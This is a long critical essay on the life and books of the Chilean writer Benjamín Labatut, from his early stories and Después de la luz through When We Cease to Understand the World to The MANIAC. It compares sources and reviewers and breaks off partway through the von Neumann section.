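# Benjamín Labatut: his life and books, from the early stories to The MANIAC

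## Upbringing, training and the first two books

Benjamín Labatut (born 1980) is a Chilean writer whose books mix the history of modern science with fiction. He became known outside Chile with his third book, *Un verdor terrible* (2020), which Adrian Nathan West translated as *When We Cease to Understand the World*. In 2023 he published *The MANIAC*, about the mathematician John von Neumann. People read him mainly for his portraits of physicists and mathematicians who made discoveries they could not fully understand. He told the American trade magazine Publishers Weekly that his aim is "to get people to look at something that they cannot comprehend". His first two books, both in Spanish, had far fewer readers.

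### Two accounts of a childhood

Labatut was born in Rotterdam, spent his childhood in The Hague, Buenos Aires and Lima, and settled in Santiago de Chile at fourteen, according to *Benjamín Labatut*, from the CCCB, a Barcelona arts centre where he has appeared as a speaker. The Booker Prizes' *Benjamín Labatut and Adrian Nathan West on When We Cease to Understand* and the Chilean journalist Pedro Pablo Guerrero's *The Elementary Particles of Benjamín Labatut* (2022) list the same three childhood cities. *Benjamin Labatut*, from his American publisher, Penguin Random House, mentions The Hague and then Chile but omits Buenos Aires and Lima.

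Labatut has called the biography on his book jackets inaccurate. When the American writer Adam Dalva asked him to correct it for *Benjamín Labatut Will Not Be Profiled*, a profile for the website Literary Hub, Labatut said that his family left the Netherlands for Chile when he was two and lived in Santiago until he was eight. His parents then moved back to The Hague, where he stayed until he was thirteen, before they all returned to Santiago. He had also spent a long time in Buenos Aires, he said, because of a girlfriend, "the one who saved me from the Lord", a joking reference to a short period of consuming religious faith in his youth.

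The biggest difference is that, by his own account, Labatut lived in Santiago for six years before spending about five in The Hague and then returning. The jacket suggests that he grew up in foreign cities and first saw Chile as a teenager. He also describes Buenos Aires as the scene of a love affair rather than a childhood home, and the two accounts differ by a year on the date of his final return. The words Dalva quotes don't mention Lima, but the quotation has an ellipsis just after the return to Santiago, so the omission is poor evidence that he never lived in Lima.

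*Publishers Weekly* supports each version on one point. It reports that Labatut attended a British school in the Netherlands until he was fourteen, the age given on the jacket, and that his family then "returned" to Chile, which makes sense only if they had lived there before. The school also helps explain his English. Labatut told Dalva that he had been completely bilingual since about the age of seven, but by his own dates he was still living in Santiago then and moved to The Hague a year later. Either he learned English before he attended the British school or one of the ages is slightly off. He still wrote his first three books in Spanish, and did not write one in English until *The MANIAC*.

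Labatut's own account deserves more trust than the jacket because it is first-hand and more detailed, and Publishers Weekly partly supports it. It still calls for some caution, since he told Dalva "the less they know the better" and spoke fondly of the days when a writer said "I" and everybody knew it was a lie.

### Journalism, Samir Nazal and the FAO

Labatut studied journalism at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. Guerrero writes that journalism gave him experiences he soon used in his fiction, and reporters appear in his early stories, usually in situations they can't handle. He began writing late, with little hope of earning a living from it. He told Dalva that however successful a South American author becomes, "you're never going to live off literature", and that a writer there starts out knowing the enterprise has failed.

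After Labatut had begun writing, friends sent him to Samir Nazal, a poet well known in Santiago's literary bohemia and by then close to death. Labatut, who calls him "the old man", remembers walking into an apartment where Nazal sat with a long, unkempt beard, covered in cigarette burns. Nazal kept everything he had written in Tupperware boxes because the roof let in the rain, and by Labatut's account he died without having published a word. MDWiki's *Benjamín Labatut*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weak source, dates their meeting to 2005. If that is right, the lessons lasted three years at most, since Nazal died in 2008. "Without the old man, I don't think I would've ever written," Labatut told Dalva, adding that he still sees Nazal in dreams and hallucinations. He dedicated his first book to Nazal, who died before it won its prize.

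For almost two decades, Labatut earned his living as what he calls a "nothing journalist" at the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). He refused promotions to keep time for writing, ate lunch alone every day for 17 years and accepted no invitations. Dalva wrote the profile when *The MANIAC* was new, so the job must have begun by about 2006, before Labatut had published a book, and he wrote both early books while employed there. According to Dalva, he concluded only with time that literature required a kind of "controlled psychosis" from him, and his larger project took off from there.

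### *La Antártica empieza aquí*

His first book, whose title means "Antarctica begins here", is a collection of seven stories. In 2009 the manuscript won the Caza de Letras prize, which was awarded by the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and the publisher Alfaguara and included publication by both. The Mexican edition came out in 2010, and Alfaguara published the book in Chile in 2012. The collection won the Santiago Municipal Prize for Literature in 2013. Anagrama, the Barcelona publisher of *Un verdor terrible*, reissued it in 2026.

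Sources date the book differently because they count from different events. Penguin Random House gives 2009, the year of the prize. Latin American Literature Today gives 2010, the year of the Mexican edition, and the interview *Benjamin Labatut* (2021) in the design magazine Domus gives 2012, the year of the Chilean edition.

The book won two prizes but found few readers. Guerrero recalls that critics and the public paid it little attention, which he attributes partly to the stories not fitting the realism then dominant in Chilean fiction. When Dalva looked for a copy, the book was out of print, and the few libraries that had it would not lend it. He eventually got pirated copies of the early work and paid the translator and critic Samuel Rutter to read them for him.

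The text now on sale may differ from the one that won in 2009. In *Primeros abismos de Labatut*, the Uruguayan reviewer Gerónimo Pose (2026) cites an interview with the newspaper *La Nación* in which Labatut said that he had completely rewritten "it" as the writer he is today. In Pose's Spanish, "it" could mean the title story or the whole collection. Either way, Pose concludes that the reader sees the first Labatut through the filter of the latest one.

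The title story opens in a newspaper office. Karol Vasek, a 64-year-old poet whose name nobody recognizes, is among the candidates for Chile's National Prize for Literature. He wrote four thin books and has published nothing for decades. A young reporter threatened with dismissal hopes to save his job by quickly writing a long article about Vasek, so he has to piece together the legend of a man who seems to have erased all trace of himself. He learns that Vasek was a soldier who suffered a sudden collapse, left the military academy, and then gathered a band of soldiers for an impossible mission. Guerrero describes it as a doomed expedition to Antarctica under a Chilean Nazi.

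The reporter has little solid evidence for any of this. He has some verses that Vasek supposedly wrote and a single witness to what Vasek did, whom he deeply mistrusts. Guerrero reads Vasek as an allusion to writers like Miguel Serrano (1917–2009) and to the uneasy fascination they have held for Chilean literature. According to ovr.news' *Labatut’s First Stories Reissued in Spain* (2026), a machine-made summary of a review in *El País*, the search becomes a mental journey towards a remote and almost hellish place.

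"Deseo" ("Desire") also features a journalist. In *El ADN literario de Benjamín Labatut*, the Argentine reviewer Marcelo Melideo (2026) explains that two men, neither aware of the other, are writing about the same person, Guadalupe Santa. Guadalupe is a *travesti*, a word that can mean a cross-dresser or a trans woman, and has fled to the Ecuadorian jungle to perform brutal sadomasochistic shows with a partner. Each night Guadalupe's skin heals by magic. One of the writers, a methodical Chilean journalist named Sebastián, tries to pin the case down with dates and facts, but the fascination with pain and bodily change overwhelms the attempt.

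Three more of the stories have no investigator at their centre:

- In "La cura de Ana" ("Ana's Cure") a teenage girl has a rare and aggressive skin disease. Her parents commit her to a sinister specialist clinic, from which she tells her own story, and she grows obsessed with medicinal baths that seem to hold the secret of a miraculous cure.
- "Países Bajos" ("The Netherlands") is a conversation in a restaurant. A woman chats to her partner about a cousin's wedding or marriage, while an old trauma shows through the small talk. Melideo takes its subject to be the way family secrets and pacts of loyalty can mark a body, literally or symbolically.
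- "Club de campo" ("Country Club") follows Marcos, a Chilean who has escaped a poisonous family and coaches the reserve polo team of a club in Argentina. He has nightmares and always smells of horse. His partner Julieta, also an expatriate, is grieving for a lost pregnancy, and a lonely call-centre worker named Paula reaches the couple by telephone.

Illness, damaged skin and exile recur throughout the stories. In the bookseller's description in READO's *La Antartica Empieza Aqui*, the common thread is the exposed body, subject to fever, desire and fanaticism. Melideo contrasts the stories, driven by isolation, uprootedness and physical pain, with the later books, driven by mathematics and physics.

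Some online catalogues describe *La Antártica empieza aquí* incorrectly. Forage, for instance, has a machine-written page that dates the book to 2023 and presents it as a life of the logician Kurt Gödel, including his marriage, his friendship with Einstein and his paranoia. The confusion may have begun with *The MANIAC*, which came out in 2023 and does feature Gödel.

### The question of Bolaño

Nearly every reviewer of the stories mentions Roberto Bolaño (1953–2003), the Chilean author of *The Savage Detectives* and *2666*. There is good evidence for the charge of imitation, mostly in the title story. Pose notes that the search for Vasek resembles the search for Cesárea Tinajero, the vanished poet of *The Savage Detectives*, and that the reporter, who wants to be a writer, reads even in the shower. Bolaño used to say that his books kept turning up wet until he caught his friend, the poet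 Mario Santiago, reading in the shower. Vasek's fascist poetry, with its eternal ice, wild men and eagles, also has precedents in Bolaño. Guerrero points to *Nazi Literature in the Americas*, a gallery of invented authors, and the short novel *Distant Star*, both from 1996.

Melideo also sees a structural resemblance. In the title story and in "Deseo", as often in Bolaño, the narrators pursue a mystery like bloodhounds but find no clear or rational solution. Rutter told Dalva that the collection was good and that its influences were obvious. Labatut has acknowledged the debt openly, saying in an interview quoted by Guerrero, "Bolaño does matter, by god he matters." In a more recent blurb for a reissue of Bolaño's *Antwerp*, which Penguin Australia prints, he wrote that Bolaño "set a new speed limit for literature".

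Guerrero nonetheless thinks that readers were wrong to take Labatut for a disciple, and that this mistake may have cooled the book's reception. He finds more emphasis in the stories on anomaly, illness and above all the threat of madness, a subject Labatut has linked to his own family history. Melideo defends Labatut by arguing that the influence goes beyond style and lies in the stories' structure, rhythm and disenchanted settings. This defence is weaker than it sounds, since a writer can borrow plots as easily as style.

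The book's contents support Guerrero's case better than either critic's arguments do. The sick girl in a clinic, the couple at dinner and the polo coach who smells of horse show no obvious debt to the hunt for a lost poet. Even "Deseo", which starts as an investigation, ends up focusing on skin. The charge holds for the title story but quickly weakens after it. Labatut was unlucky, or careless, in putting that story first and naming the book after it. If he did rewrite it for 2026, he could have removed the resemblances, but Pose still found them.

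Melideo also claims that Labatut's literary DNA was already fully formed in his debut, down to a surgical prose without a wasted word. But Labatut says he writes much better now, so some of the precision Melideo admires may come from the 2026 rewriting. Guerrero and Rutter both gave their opinions before the reissue, which makes them more reliable guides to how well Labatut wrote when he was younger.

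### *Después de la luz*

Hueders published Labatut's second book, *Después de la luz* ("After the Light"), in 2016, four years after the Chilean edition of the stories. The CCCB describes it as a set of notes on the idea of the void, drawn from science, philosophy and history, which Labatut wrote after a serious personal crisis. It has no plots or invented characters like those in the stories.

The book opens with the crisis. Guerrero describes a narrator who recalls a time of insomnia and an "intense feeling of unreality". Rutter, in his report to Dalva, identifies the sufferer as Labatut himself. According to Rutter, Labatut fell into extreme melancholy, and then, from one day to the next, the world stopped feeling real to him. Medication and therapy did not help, and in the end he tried to recover by reading.

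The rest of the book takes the form of that reading. Labatut links fragments, some only a few lines long, by association, with little cause and effect between them. Many concern scientific findings about the origin of the universe and of life. Others draw on religious symbolism, ancestral views of the cosmos, mystical rites, once-neglected writers and esoteric doctrines. The novelist Matías Celedón, quoted in Domus, called the result "a system of apparent links". The phrase is fair because Labatut can place a discovery in astrophysics beside a mystic's vision without claiming that one explains the other, and the reader has to decide whether the link is real.

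The book's only large structure comes from alchemy. Labatut named its three parts after the colours that alchemists believed matter had to pass through to reach perfection: *nigredo* (blackness), *albedo* (whiteness) and *rubedo* (redness). They are usually taken to stand for decay, purification and completion, an order that suits a book with a breakdown on its first pages.

Guerrero admires *Después de la luz*, which he calls a captivating cabinet of curiosities. He says it should be read slowly because its images are dense and mostly disquieting, though its sentences are plain. He finds in it, at every scale from the cell to the stars, a dark zone that holds the threat of chaos. He also denies that *Un verdor terrible* was a turning point in Labatut's work. In his view, this third book deepened the ideas of the second and arranged them differently, with more narrative and less fragmentation.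 The descriptions of the two early books support this. The stories already had the madness and the suffering bodies, but *Después de la luz* was the first book Labatut built out of scientific discoveries, and the work that made him famous is closer to it than to the stories.

Labatut told Dalva that *Después de la luz* was "not something I want many people to see". He gave no explicit reason, but his memory of the reviews may partly explain it. He recalls Chilean critics likening him to the people he hates most, "spiritual charlatans", or writers in love with their own nonsense. The Booker Prizes' biography calls both early books "award-winning works of fiction", but *Después de la luz* is a set of notes on the void, and the two awards that his biographers name both went to the stories.

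His dislike of confession may also have played a part. In the same conversation he said that everything he had written in the previous ten years was about the world and other people's ideas, and that he avoided self-expression as much as he could. *Después de la luz*, which falls within that period, begins with his own collapse.

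## Un verdor terrible and its international success

In the five texts of *Un verdor terrible* (2020), Labatut turned from his own crisis to those of scientists and mathematicians. The Irish novelist John Banville called the book a "nonfiction novel", a book that tells real events with a novelist's methods. Labatut told The Booker Prizes that it was not a novel, a story collection or an essay. In another interview, which Guerrero quotes, he said it contained one somewhat impure essay, a novella and two stories "that try not to be stories". That count leaves out a short epilogue.

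### The five texts

In *Interview with Benjamín Labatut*, from his German publisher, Labatut says that in "Prussian Blue", the book's essay, he simply followed one molecule, hydrogen cyanide. The trail starts in the early eighteenth century with Johann Conrad Dippel, a theologian and alchemist who boiled blood, bones, antlers and hooves in search of an elixir of life. His brew led by accident to Prussian blue, the first modern synthetic pigment. In 1782 the chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele produced cyanide by stirring a pot of the pigment with a spoon that carried traces of sulphuric acid.

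Most of the later pages concern Fritz Haber, a German chemist of Jewish descent. In 1907 Haber extracted nitrogen directly from the air, which made artificial fertiliser possible and, according to Labatut, saved hundreds of millions of people from starvation. In 1915 he directed the gas attack at Ypres. His wife, Clara, accused him of perverting science and killed herself at the end of a party he gave while on leave. After the war he helped create Zyklon, a cyanide pesticide. He died in 1934, before the Nazis used a form of the pesticide to murder his half-sister, his nephews and countless other Jews.

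Labatut tells this out of order. He opens with Hermann Göring on the eve of the Nuremberg trials, his fingers and toes stained red from taking more than a hundred painkillers a day, and moves on to Napoleon, Rasputin and Alan Turing. *Quantum Influencers*, a hostile review in the London Review of Books, complains that so much loosely connected information "clogs the mind". The reviewer also objects to Labatut's habit of joining two facts by remarking that somebody did not know what would happen later. The habit soon grows tiresome, but the material has more order than the review allows. Göring and Turing both died of cyanide, and Rasputin's killers are said to have tried it on him.

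The next text, "Schwarzschild's Singularity", grew out of a passing remark Labatut heard in a talk on string theory. Karl Schwarzschild, an astronomer, volunteered for the German army in the First World War. At the front, while a disease covered his skin in blisters, he found the first exact solution to the equations of general relativity, within weeks of Einstein publishing them. The solution describes how a star's mass bends space and time around it. It also contains a singularity, a place where the mathematics breaks down, which physicists much later connected with black holes. Labatut's dying Schwarzschild wonders whether millions of human minds, pressed together for a single end, could produce something similar.

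"The Heart of the Heart" links the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki with the older Alexander Grothendieck (1928–2014). Mochizuki had put forward a proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. It interested Labatut because other mathematicians could neither confirm nor refute it. Grothendieck cared less about numbers or curves than about the relations between them, and he looked for what he called a motive, a common source behind the different forms a mathematical object can take. He gave up research at the height of his career, partly because he had come to think that it served military technology. He founded a commune and spent his last years as a hermit in the south of France. He said that no one should suffer from what he had found, and he spoke of "the shadow of a new horror" without explaining it.

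The novella, which gave the English edition its title, fills about half the book. It is about the rivalry between two versions of quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. The two versions appeared less than six months apart. Werner Heisenberg used only observable quantities, which he arranged in tables of numbers. Erwin Schrödinger described the same phenomena with a wave, which was much easier to picture. The versions are mathematically equivalent, but they suggest very different ideas of what an atom is.

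Labatut puts each man through a feverish ordeal. On the island of Heligoland in 1925, Heisenberg hallucinates an obscene encounter between the poets Goethe and Hafez and emerges with his theory. Schrödinger works at a Swiss tuberculosis clinic and becomes obsessed with Miss Herwig, the director's teenage daughter. The rivalry culminates at a conference in Brussels in October 1927, where Heisenberg and his allies prevail over Einstein.

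"The Night Gardener", the epilogue, takes place in a Chilean mountain town where fire has destroyed the forests and somebody has been poisoning dogs with cyanide for years. The narrator meets a neighbour who gardens in the dark because, he says, the plants are asleep then. The neighbour talks about Haber, and later reveals that he himself was a promising mathematician who quit after discovering Grothendieck's work. Guerrero finds this text the closest to the stories in Labatut's first book.

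### A growing share of fiction

Labatut writes in the acknowledgements that "the quantity of fiction grows throughout the book." He told The Booker Prizes that the opening text has only six invented lines, and Full Stop, an American review site, places the invention in its final paragraph. There Haber leaves a letter confessing his guilt about fertiliser, not gas. He fears that plants fed by the nitrogen will smother the world. The Spanish title comes from this invented image.

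After that, the fiction increases more suddenly than gradually. In *Author Q&A* (Dahn, 2022), an interview for Physics Today, Labatut says that the Schwarzschild text "reads like nonfiction, but it's absolutely fiction". He explains that the real Schwarzschild "died without knowing what he had discovered", which was not a good story. Yet in the German interview he says that all the stories rest on "hard facts". Both statements can be true of the same text, since Schwarzschild's solution, the war and his disease are real, but the forebodings he has as he dies are invented.

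Labatut gives two reasons for using more fiction as the book goes on. The ideas become more abstract, and he needed fiction to keep readers interested in material that he calls "usually very boring". He also wanted to show how the discoveries hurt the people who made them, and he thinks a writer can enter another person's mind only through fiction. The first reason better explains the order of the texts, because the second applies equally to Haber, whom Labatut wrote about almost without invention.

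Labatut says he did not plan any of this. He told Dahn that he first wrote the entire book as nonfiction and then decided that it was not enough, because "literature demands meaning, and it demands imagination". The New York Review of Books, whose book-publishing arm brought out the American edition, compares the gradual loss of certainty to the passage from classical to quantum physics. The comparison fits the finished book well, but if his account of the drafts is right, he arrived at the parallel while revising.

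### Heisenberg's night in Copenhagen

One scene in the novella illustrates this mixture. Niels Bohr, Heisenberg's superior in Copenhagen, has gone away after a series of arguments. Heisenberg walks for hours in the park and takes shelter in the only bar still open, where a stranger forces a drugged drink on him and demands to know when people ceased to understand the world. Heisenberg escapes and, his pupils dilated, sees tiny lights whose trails look like separate points with nothing between them. They lead him to the uncertainty principle: the more exactly one fixes a particle's position, the less exactly one can know its momentum. He then has a vision of Hiroshima in which burned figures surround him.

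Guerrero identifies the stranger as the German critic and philosopher Walter Benjamin. The London Review of Books, which retells the scene in more detail, does not name him.

Much of the setting is documented. Heisenberg worked out the principle in Copenhagen early in 1927, while Bohr was away, and later remembered a night walk in the park behind the institute. The points of light also have a real counterpart. Heisenberg had been puzzling over the tracks that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, a container of vapour, and realised that a track is only a row of droplets, each marking the electron's approximate position. Benjamin also spent time in Denmark, but in the 1930s. Guerrero puts the gap between the two men's stays at ten years and calls the meeting an "obvious anachronism with a hint of plausibility".

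Labatut invented the encounter, the drink, the speech and the vision of a bomb dropped 18 years later. He kept the place, Bohr's absence and the physical idea, but replaced the reasoning behind it with a drug. Readers who know no physics can't see this substitution, which matters because the real Heisenberg reached the idea by thinking hard about an experiment.

### The English version

The translator, Adrian Nathan West, received the manuscript long before the Spanish edition came out. He and Labatut went over many parts of it together before West produced a final draft, and West told The Booker Prizes that he had never worked so collaboratively. Labatut was then "deeply involved in the editing" because he wanted the translation to be a book in its own right. West looked for the original sources of quotations to avoid translating a translation, which was especially useful in the Grothendieck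 section. Some errors remained, including a reference to a "Ministry of Home Safety" in wartime Britain, which the London Review of Books noticed. The actual name was the Ministry of Home Security.

Labatut wrote "The Night Gardener" in English first and then had to translate it into Spanish. He told Dahn that he prefers the English version of the whole book, which annoys people in Chile. He also credited a copyeditor, Robina Pelham Burn, whose work had gone unacknowledged.

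According to West, *verdor* means "verdure" or "greenness", but the general feeling was that "verdure" sounded stilted and "greenness" flat, so the English title changed. He rejects "A Terrible Greening", a rendering he traces to Banville's review. The German publisher also changed the title, to *Das blinde Licht* ("The Blind Light").

Pushkin Press published *When We Cease to Understand the World* in hardback on 3 September 2020, according to Mr B's Emporium, a British bookshop, and the London Review Bookshop dates the paperback to 6 May 2021. Kirkus Reviews dates the American edition, from New York Review Books, to 14 September 2021. Some references give 2021 for both English editions, which is a year late for the British one. British readers had the book in the same year as Spanish ones, which West's early start made possible.

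### Prizes, lists and translations

The 2021 International Booker Prize, a yearly British award for fiction translated into English, brought the book its first wide attention. The judges read 123 entries, according to DW's *David Diop wins International Booker Prize*. They put Labatut on a longlist of 13 and, in April, on a shortlist of six. He compared the longlisting to an earthquake felt from very far away. On 2 June, the judges chose David Diop's novel about Senegalese soldiers who fought for France in the First World War, according to The Booker Prizes' *At Night All blood is Black wins the 2021 International Booker Prize* (2021). Diop shared the £50,000 prize with his translator, Anna Moschovakis.

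In July Barack Obama included the book in his summer reading list, which Penguin Random House still mentions at the top of its page. The American edition was two months away, so whoever picked the book had read an advance copy or the British edition. "He made me famous in my country, with one tweet," Labatut told the BBC, adding that he didn't much like being recognised. He said that, for his own sanity, he preferred to believe an adviser had compiled the list. "I don't care what politicians read," he told Dahn the following January.

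That autumn the book reached the shortlist for the National Book Award for Translated Literature, an American prize. Labatut says he had to look up its importance on Google. The New York Times Book Review then named the book one of the ten best of 2021, as Penguin Random House Canada notes. It was also a finalist for a Los Angeles Times award for first fiction, although it was his third book. In 2024 The New York Times ranked it 83rd among the best books of the century so far.

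According to an author's note in Lampoon magazine, the book won the Galileo prize in 2022. The prize rewards the popularisation of science, which makes it an odd honour for a work that Labatut insists is fiction.

The number of translations rose early. Anagrama counted 22 languages on the jacket of his next book, which it prepared in September 2021, and Guerrero wrote of "over twenty" in February 2022. Lampoon later wrote of "dozens", which is too vague to show how far the total has risen since.

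### The dispute over fact and fiction

Ruth Franklin reviewed the translation for The New Yorker in September 2021. She admired it, and The Booker Prizes' *When We Cease to Understand the World* reprints her description of it as "compact and potent as a capsule of cyanide". But she also found something "questionable, even nightmarish" in the project. Her worry was partly political. Policy Magazine's *A Cautionary Tale on the Perils of Asking Too Many Questions?* quotes her point that many Americans were denying even scientific fact, the material Labatut works with. She asked whether it was responsible for a writer of fiction or of history to pay "so little attention to the line between the two".

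When Kelsey Nowakowski raised the criticism in an interview for Lampoon, Labatut replied: "I'm not a history writer. I write fiction and clearly nothing else." He said he had the same responsibility as all writers, to beauty and to truth. He had already told Domus that he looks for "what is true, not necessarily what is real". Dalva answers Franklin directly, saying that "artmaking of this caliber is a responsible human act". *The Truthful Distortions of 'The MANIAC'*, in The Millions, defends Labatut by comparing him to the German writer W. G. Sebald, who also admitted to adulterating the truth in search of a higher one.

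Dalva's answer is more a compliment than an argument, and Sebald's example shows only that a distinguished writer did something similar. Labatut's own reply deals with any charge of deceit, since he tells readers in print that the book is fiction, but he does so at the very end and doesn't mark which parts he made up. Saying that he isn't a historian doesn't help much either, because Franklin's question also covered novelists.

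The London Review of Books unintentionally supplies the best evidence for her side. Its reviewer quotes Labatut's line that Einstein, answering Schwarzschild's letter in 1915, was "unaware that he was writing to a dead man", and accepts it as true, although Schwarzschild didn't die until May 1916. If a critic looking for faults could miss that error, ordinary readers are unlikely to notice it.

Labatut himself can be careless about the line between fact and fiction. In the German interview he states as fact that Schrödinger put his lover's pearls in his ears to concentrate while they stayed at Arosa, in the Alps, but he told Dahn he was sure the story was apocryphal. Nobody knows the woman's name, as he says in both interviews. In the novella he replaces her with a gravely ill girl whom Schrödinger caresses while she sleeps. Readers who take the scene for biography will believe something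 false and ugly about Schrödinger.

Franklin's political worry seems weaker. Labatut gives readers no reason to doubt relativity or quantum mechanics, and he says he tries to be as precise as he can about the science. He mostly invents details about how scientists lived and how their ideas came to them. Her objection still holds on those subjects, and neither he nor Dalva has really answered it.

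### *La piedra de la locura*

Labatut's next book, *La piedra de la locura* ("The Stone of Madness"), was much shorter. Anagrama published it in Spain on 20 October 2021, according to Fahrenheit Magazine. It consists of two essays, and ITESO's library record lists it at 71 pages. The title refers to a Hieronymus Bosch painting in which a surgeon cuts the supposed stone of madness out of a man's head. Labatut had tried out some of the material in March 2021 in a lecture for Milan Digital Week, with the same three main figures: H. P. Lovecraft, David Hilbert and Philip K. Dick.

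*La piedra de la locura* (Labatut, 2021) begins with the American horror writer Lovecraft, who in the summer of 1926 glimpsed "the shadow of a new kind of horror". Labatut had already quoted a nearly identical phrase from Grothendieck. In "The Call of Cthulhu", Lovecraft predicted that the separate sciences would one day fit together and reveal something so terrifying that people would go mad or flee into a new dark age.

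Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his time, hoped for the opposite. He wanted to find out whether all of mathematics could rest on a few unquestionable axioms, at a time when paradoxes were threatening the whole field. Labatut suggests that Hilbert was also looking, perhaps unconsciously, for certainty while fascism spread across Europe. In a lecture at Königsberg in 1930, Hilbert declared that science has no insoluble problems and ended with the words "We must know! We will know!" Labatut then jumps to a talk that the science-fiction writer Dick gave in Metz, France, in 1977. After a series of visions, Dick had come to believe that the everyday world was not the real one.

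Labatut gets facts wrong even in his essays. He writes that Hilbert was a little over seventy at Königsberg, when he was 68, and he places Metz in the north-west of France instead of the north-east.

In the same essay, Labatut turns to Chile, where mass protests broke out in late 2019. He connects the events behind the protests with a general inability to understand the world. Guerrero considers this part valuable but thinks it adds nothing as literature to what Labatut had already written.

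He much prefers the other essay, in which Labatut writes about the strange readers whom his books about madness attract. One woman sends him paranoid messages and, according to Samuel Rutter, who read the book for Dalva, accuses him of plagiarising her work. Guerrero calls the exchange "supposed" and notices that the essay gradually becomes something close to a short story. The woman may be real, partly real or invented, and the accusation is not evidence that Labatut copied anyone.

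## The MANIAC, a book written in English

*The MANIAC*, Labatut's longest book, came out in the United States on 3 October 2023. Its three parts deal with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, the mathematician John von Neumann and Lee Sedol, a South Korean master of the board game Go. Labatut got the idea from George Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral*, a history of the computer that von Neumann built at Princeton.

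### The change of language

Labatut wrote The MANIAC in English, without his translator, Adrian Nathan West. When Dalva asked why, Labatut, who has been bilingual since childhood, answered by quoting the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges so as not to "get in too much trouble". He said Borges had called English "a far finer language than Spanish".

He was blunter with Emily Donaldson of the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. Her interview, published on 6 October 2023, is the original source of his often-repeated remark that English is his "preferred form of thought". He told her that he does most, if not all, of his reading in English, and that "clean" prose is almost impossible in Spanish because so many of its sounds clash. He also gave her Borges's reasons, which are that English is both Germanic and Latin, so it has pairs like "kingly" and "regal" that don't mean quite the same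 thing, and that a writer can do almost anything with its verbs and prepositions.

His reading is the most convincing of these reasons, and he already preferred the English version of *Un verdor terrible*. His complaint about Spanish is odd, since he had already published four books in it.

Anagrama published the Spanish text later in 2023. Even the Italian translation came out well before it, according to *La magia della scienza* (Fasano, 2025). It is not certain who made the Spanish version. The opening pages of *MANIAC* that Anagrama released (Labatut, 2023) list no translator. The Chilean critic Grínor Rojo's bibliography in *Jugar con fuego* (2024) doesn't list one either, although it credits the translators of Karl Marx and other foreign authors. Labatut may well have made the Spanish version himself, as he had with "The Night Gardener", but the missing credit doesn't prove it.

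The question affects how far one can trust Chilean opinions of his style, because the critics Rojo and Lorena Amaro are both judging sentences that Labatut first wrote in English. Rojo compares the momentum of the prose to that of Faulkner and García Márquez at their best. Amaro, whom Fasano quotes, complains of a "neutral Spanish" that doesn't invite readers to lose themselves in the writing.

### The machine in the title

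MANIAC stands for Mathematical Analyzer, Numerical Integrator and Computer. The machine began running in 1952 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs. Its main purpose was to do calculations for hydrogen bombs. The mathematician Nicholas Metropolis was in charge of it. According to The New York Review of Books, the physicist George Gamow joked that the name meant "Metropolis and Neumann Invent Awful Contraption". Nautilus' *The Creeping Techno-Horror of "The MANIAC"* (2023) dates the machine several years too early, to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

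After the war, von Neumann led a project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to build a computer, with Julian Bigelow as chief engineer, and Los Alamos based its own machine on theirs. Both machines kept their instructions in the same memory as their data, so people could give them a new task without rewiring them. Most computers still use this arrangement, which engineers call the von Neumann architecture.

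Some writers, including Dyson and Labatut, also use the name MANIAC for the Princeton computer. In Labatut's book, von Neumann promises the American military a machine powerful enough for the hydrogen bomb and builds it at the Institute. According to the New York Review, he also wanted it to predict the weather, mainly because he thought a country that could predict the weather could control it and use it in war.

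### Paul Ehrenfest

The first part, "Paul or The Discovery of the Irrational", is only about twenty pages long. It opens on the morning of 25 September 1933, when Ehrenfest walked into an institute for disabled children in Amsterdam, shot his fourteen-year-old son Vassily and then shot himself. Ehrenfest died at once and the boy some hours later. Vassily, whom nearly everyone called Wassik, had Down syndrome and joints so painful that he often had to crawl. Labatut describes him dragging himself along the hall carpets to be the first to greet Albert Einstein, a family friend, and writing home that he was in love with two classmates and his teacher.

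Ehrenfest had moved Wassik from a clinic in Jena because he thought the boy was unsafe in Germany under the Nazis. Labatut writes that Wassik arrived in Amsterdam in January 1933. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January, so either Ehrenfest acted within two days or the month is wrong.

Labatut's Ehrenfest is above all a teacher, and he despairs of a physics that gives correct answers nobody can picture. He calls the young quantum physicists a sausage factory. When physicists in Copenhagen staged a parody of *Faust* in 1932, they made him Faust and Wolfgang Pauli Mephistopheles, who fails to persuade Faust to believe in a new particle, the neutrino. At the end he waits on a station platform with a Passover song running through his head. He could still walk away, but he boards the train on legs as stiff as an automaton's.

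Labatut told Publishers Weekly that Ehrenfest is "the closest to my heart" of the men in the book. In El Llanquihue's *Labatut* (2023), a Chilean newspaper report of his visit to Barcelona, he described the book as a rite that begins with a sacrifice, because the new can only be born if what came before is sacrificed. This makes the murder of a child sound grander than it was. The account of Wassik, with his postcards and two girlfriends, is much better than this theory.

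The historian Alma Steingart (2024), in *Benjamin Labatut, The MANIAC*, objects that Labatut traces Ehrenfest's suicide to a mind in turmoil rather than to the violence of the world around him. This objection is too harsh, since the threat to Wassik comes up in the second paragraph. Labatut's Ehrenfest believes that the same evil has corrupted science and politics.

### Von Neumann and his witnesses

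The middle part, "John or The Mad Dreams of Reason", is 238 pages long. Relatives, friends and colleagues take turns describing von Neumann, who never narrates. Dalva counts fourteen narrators and Rojo seventeen. They were all real people, but Labatut invented most of what they say.

They begin with von Neumann at seven in Budapest, staying up all night to work out how punched cards control an automatic loom. As a young man he joins David Hilbert's campaign to rest all of mathematics on a few axioms, a subject Labatut had already covered in *La piedra de la locura*. At Königsberg in September 1930 the logician Kurt Gödel ends that hope with his proof that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Labatut's von Neumann takes this as a personal catastrophe and never works on the foundations of mathematics again. Gödel later became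 mentally ill, while von Neumann's destination was "not the sanitarium but the Pentagon", as the American critic Ed Simon writes in *Nightmares of Reason* (2023).

In America he helps to design the atomic bomb and becomes fascinated by the punched-card calculators at Los Alamos. With the economist Oskar Morgenstern he develops game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, which he later applies to nuclear war. His last obsession is machines that could copy themselves and evolve. Nils Aall Barricelli, who simulated evolving organisms on the Princeton computer, accuses von Neumann of stealing his ideas.

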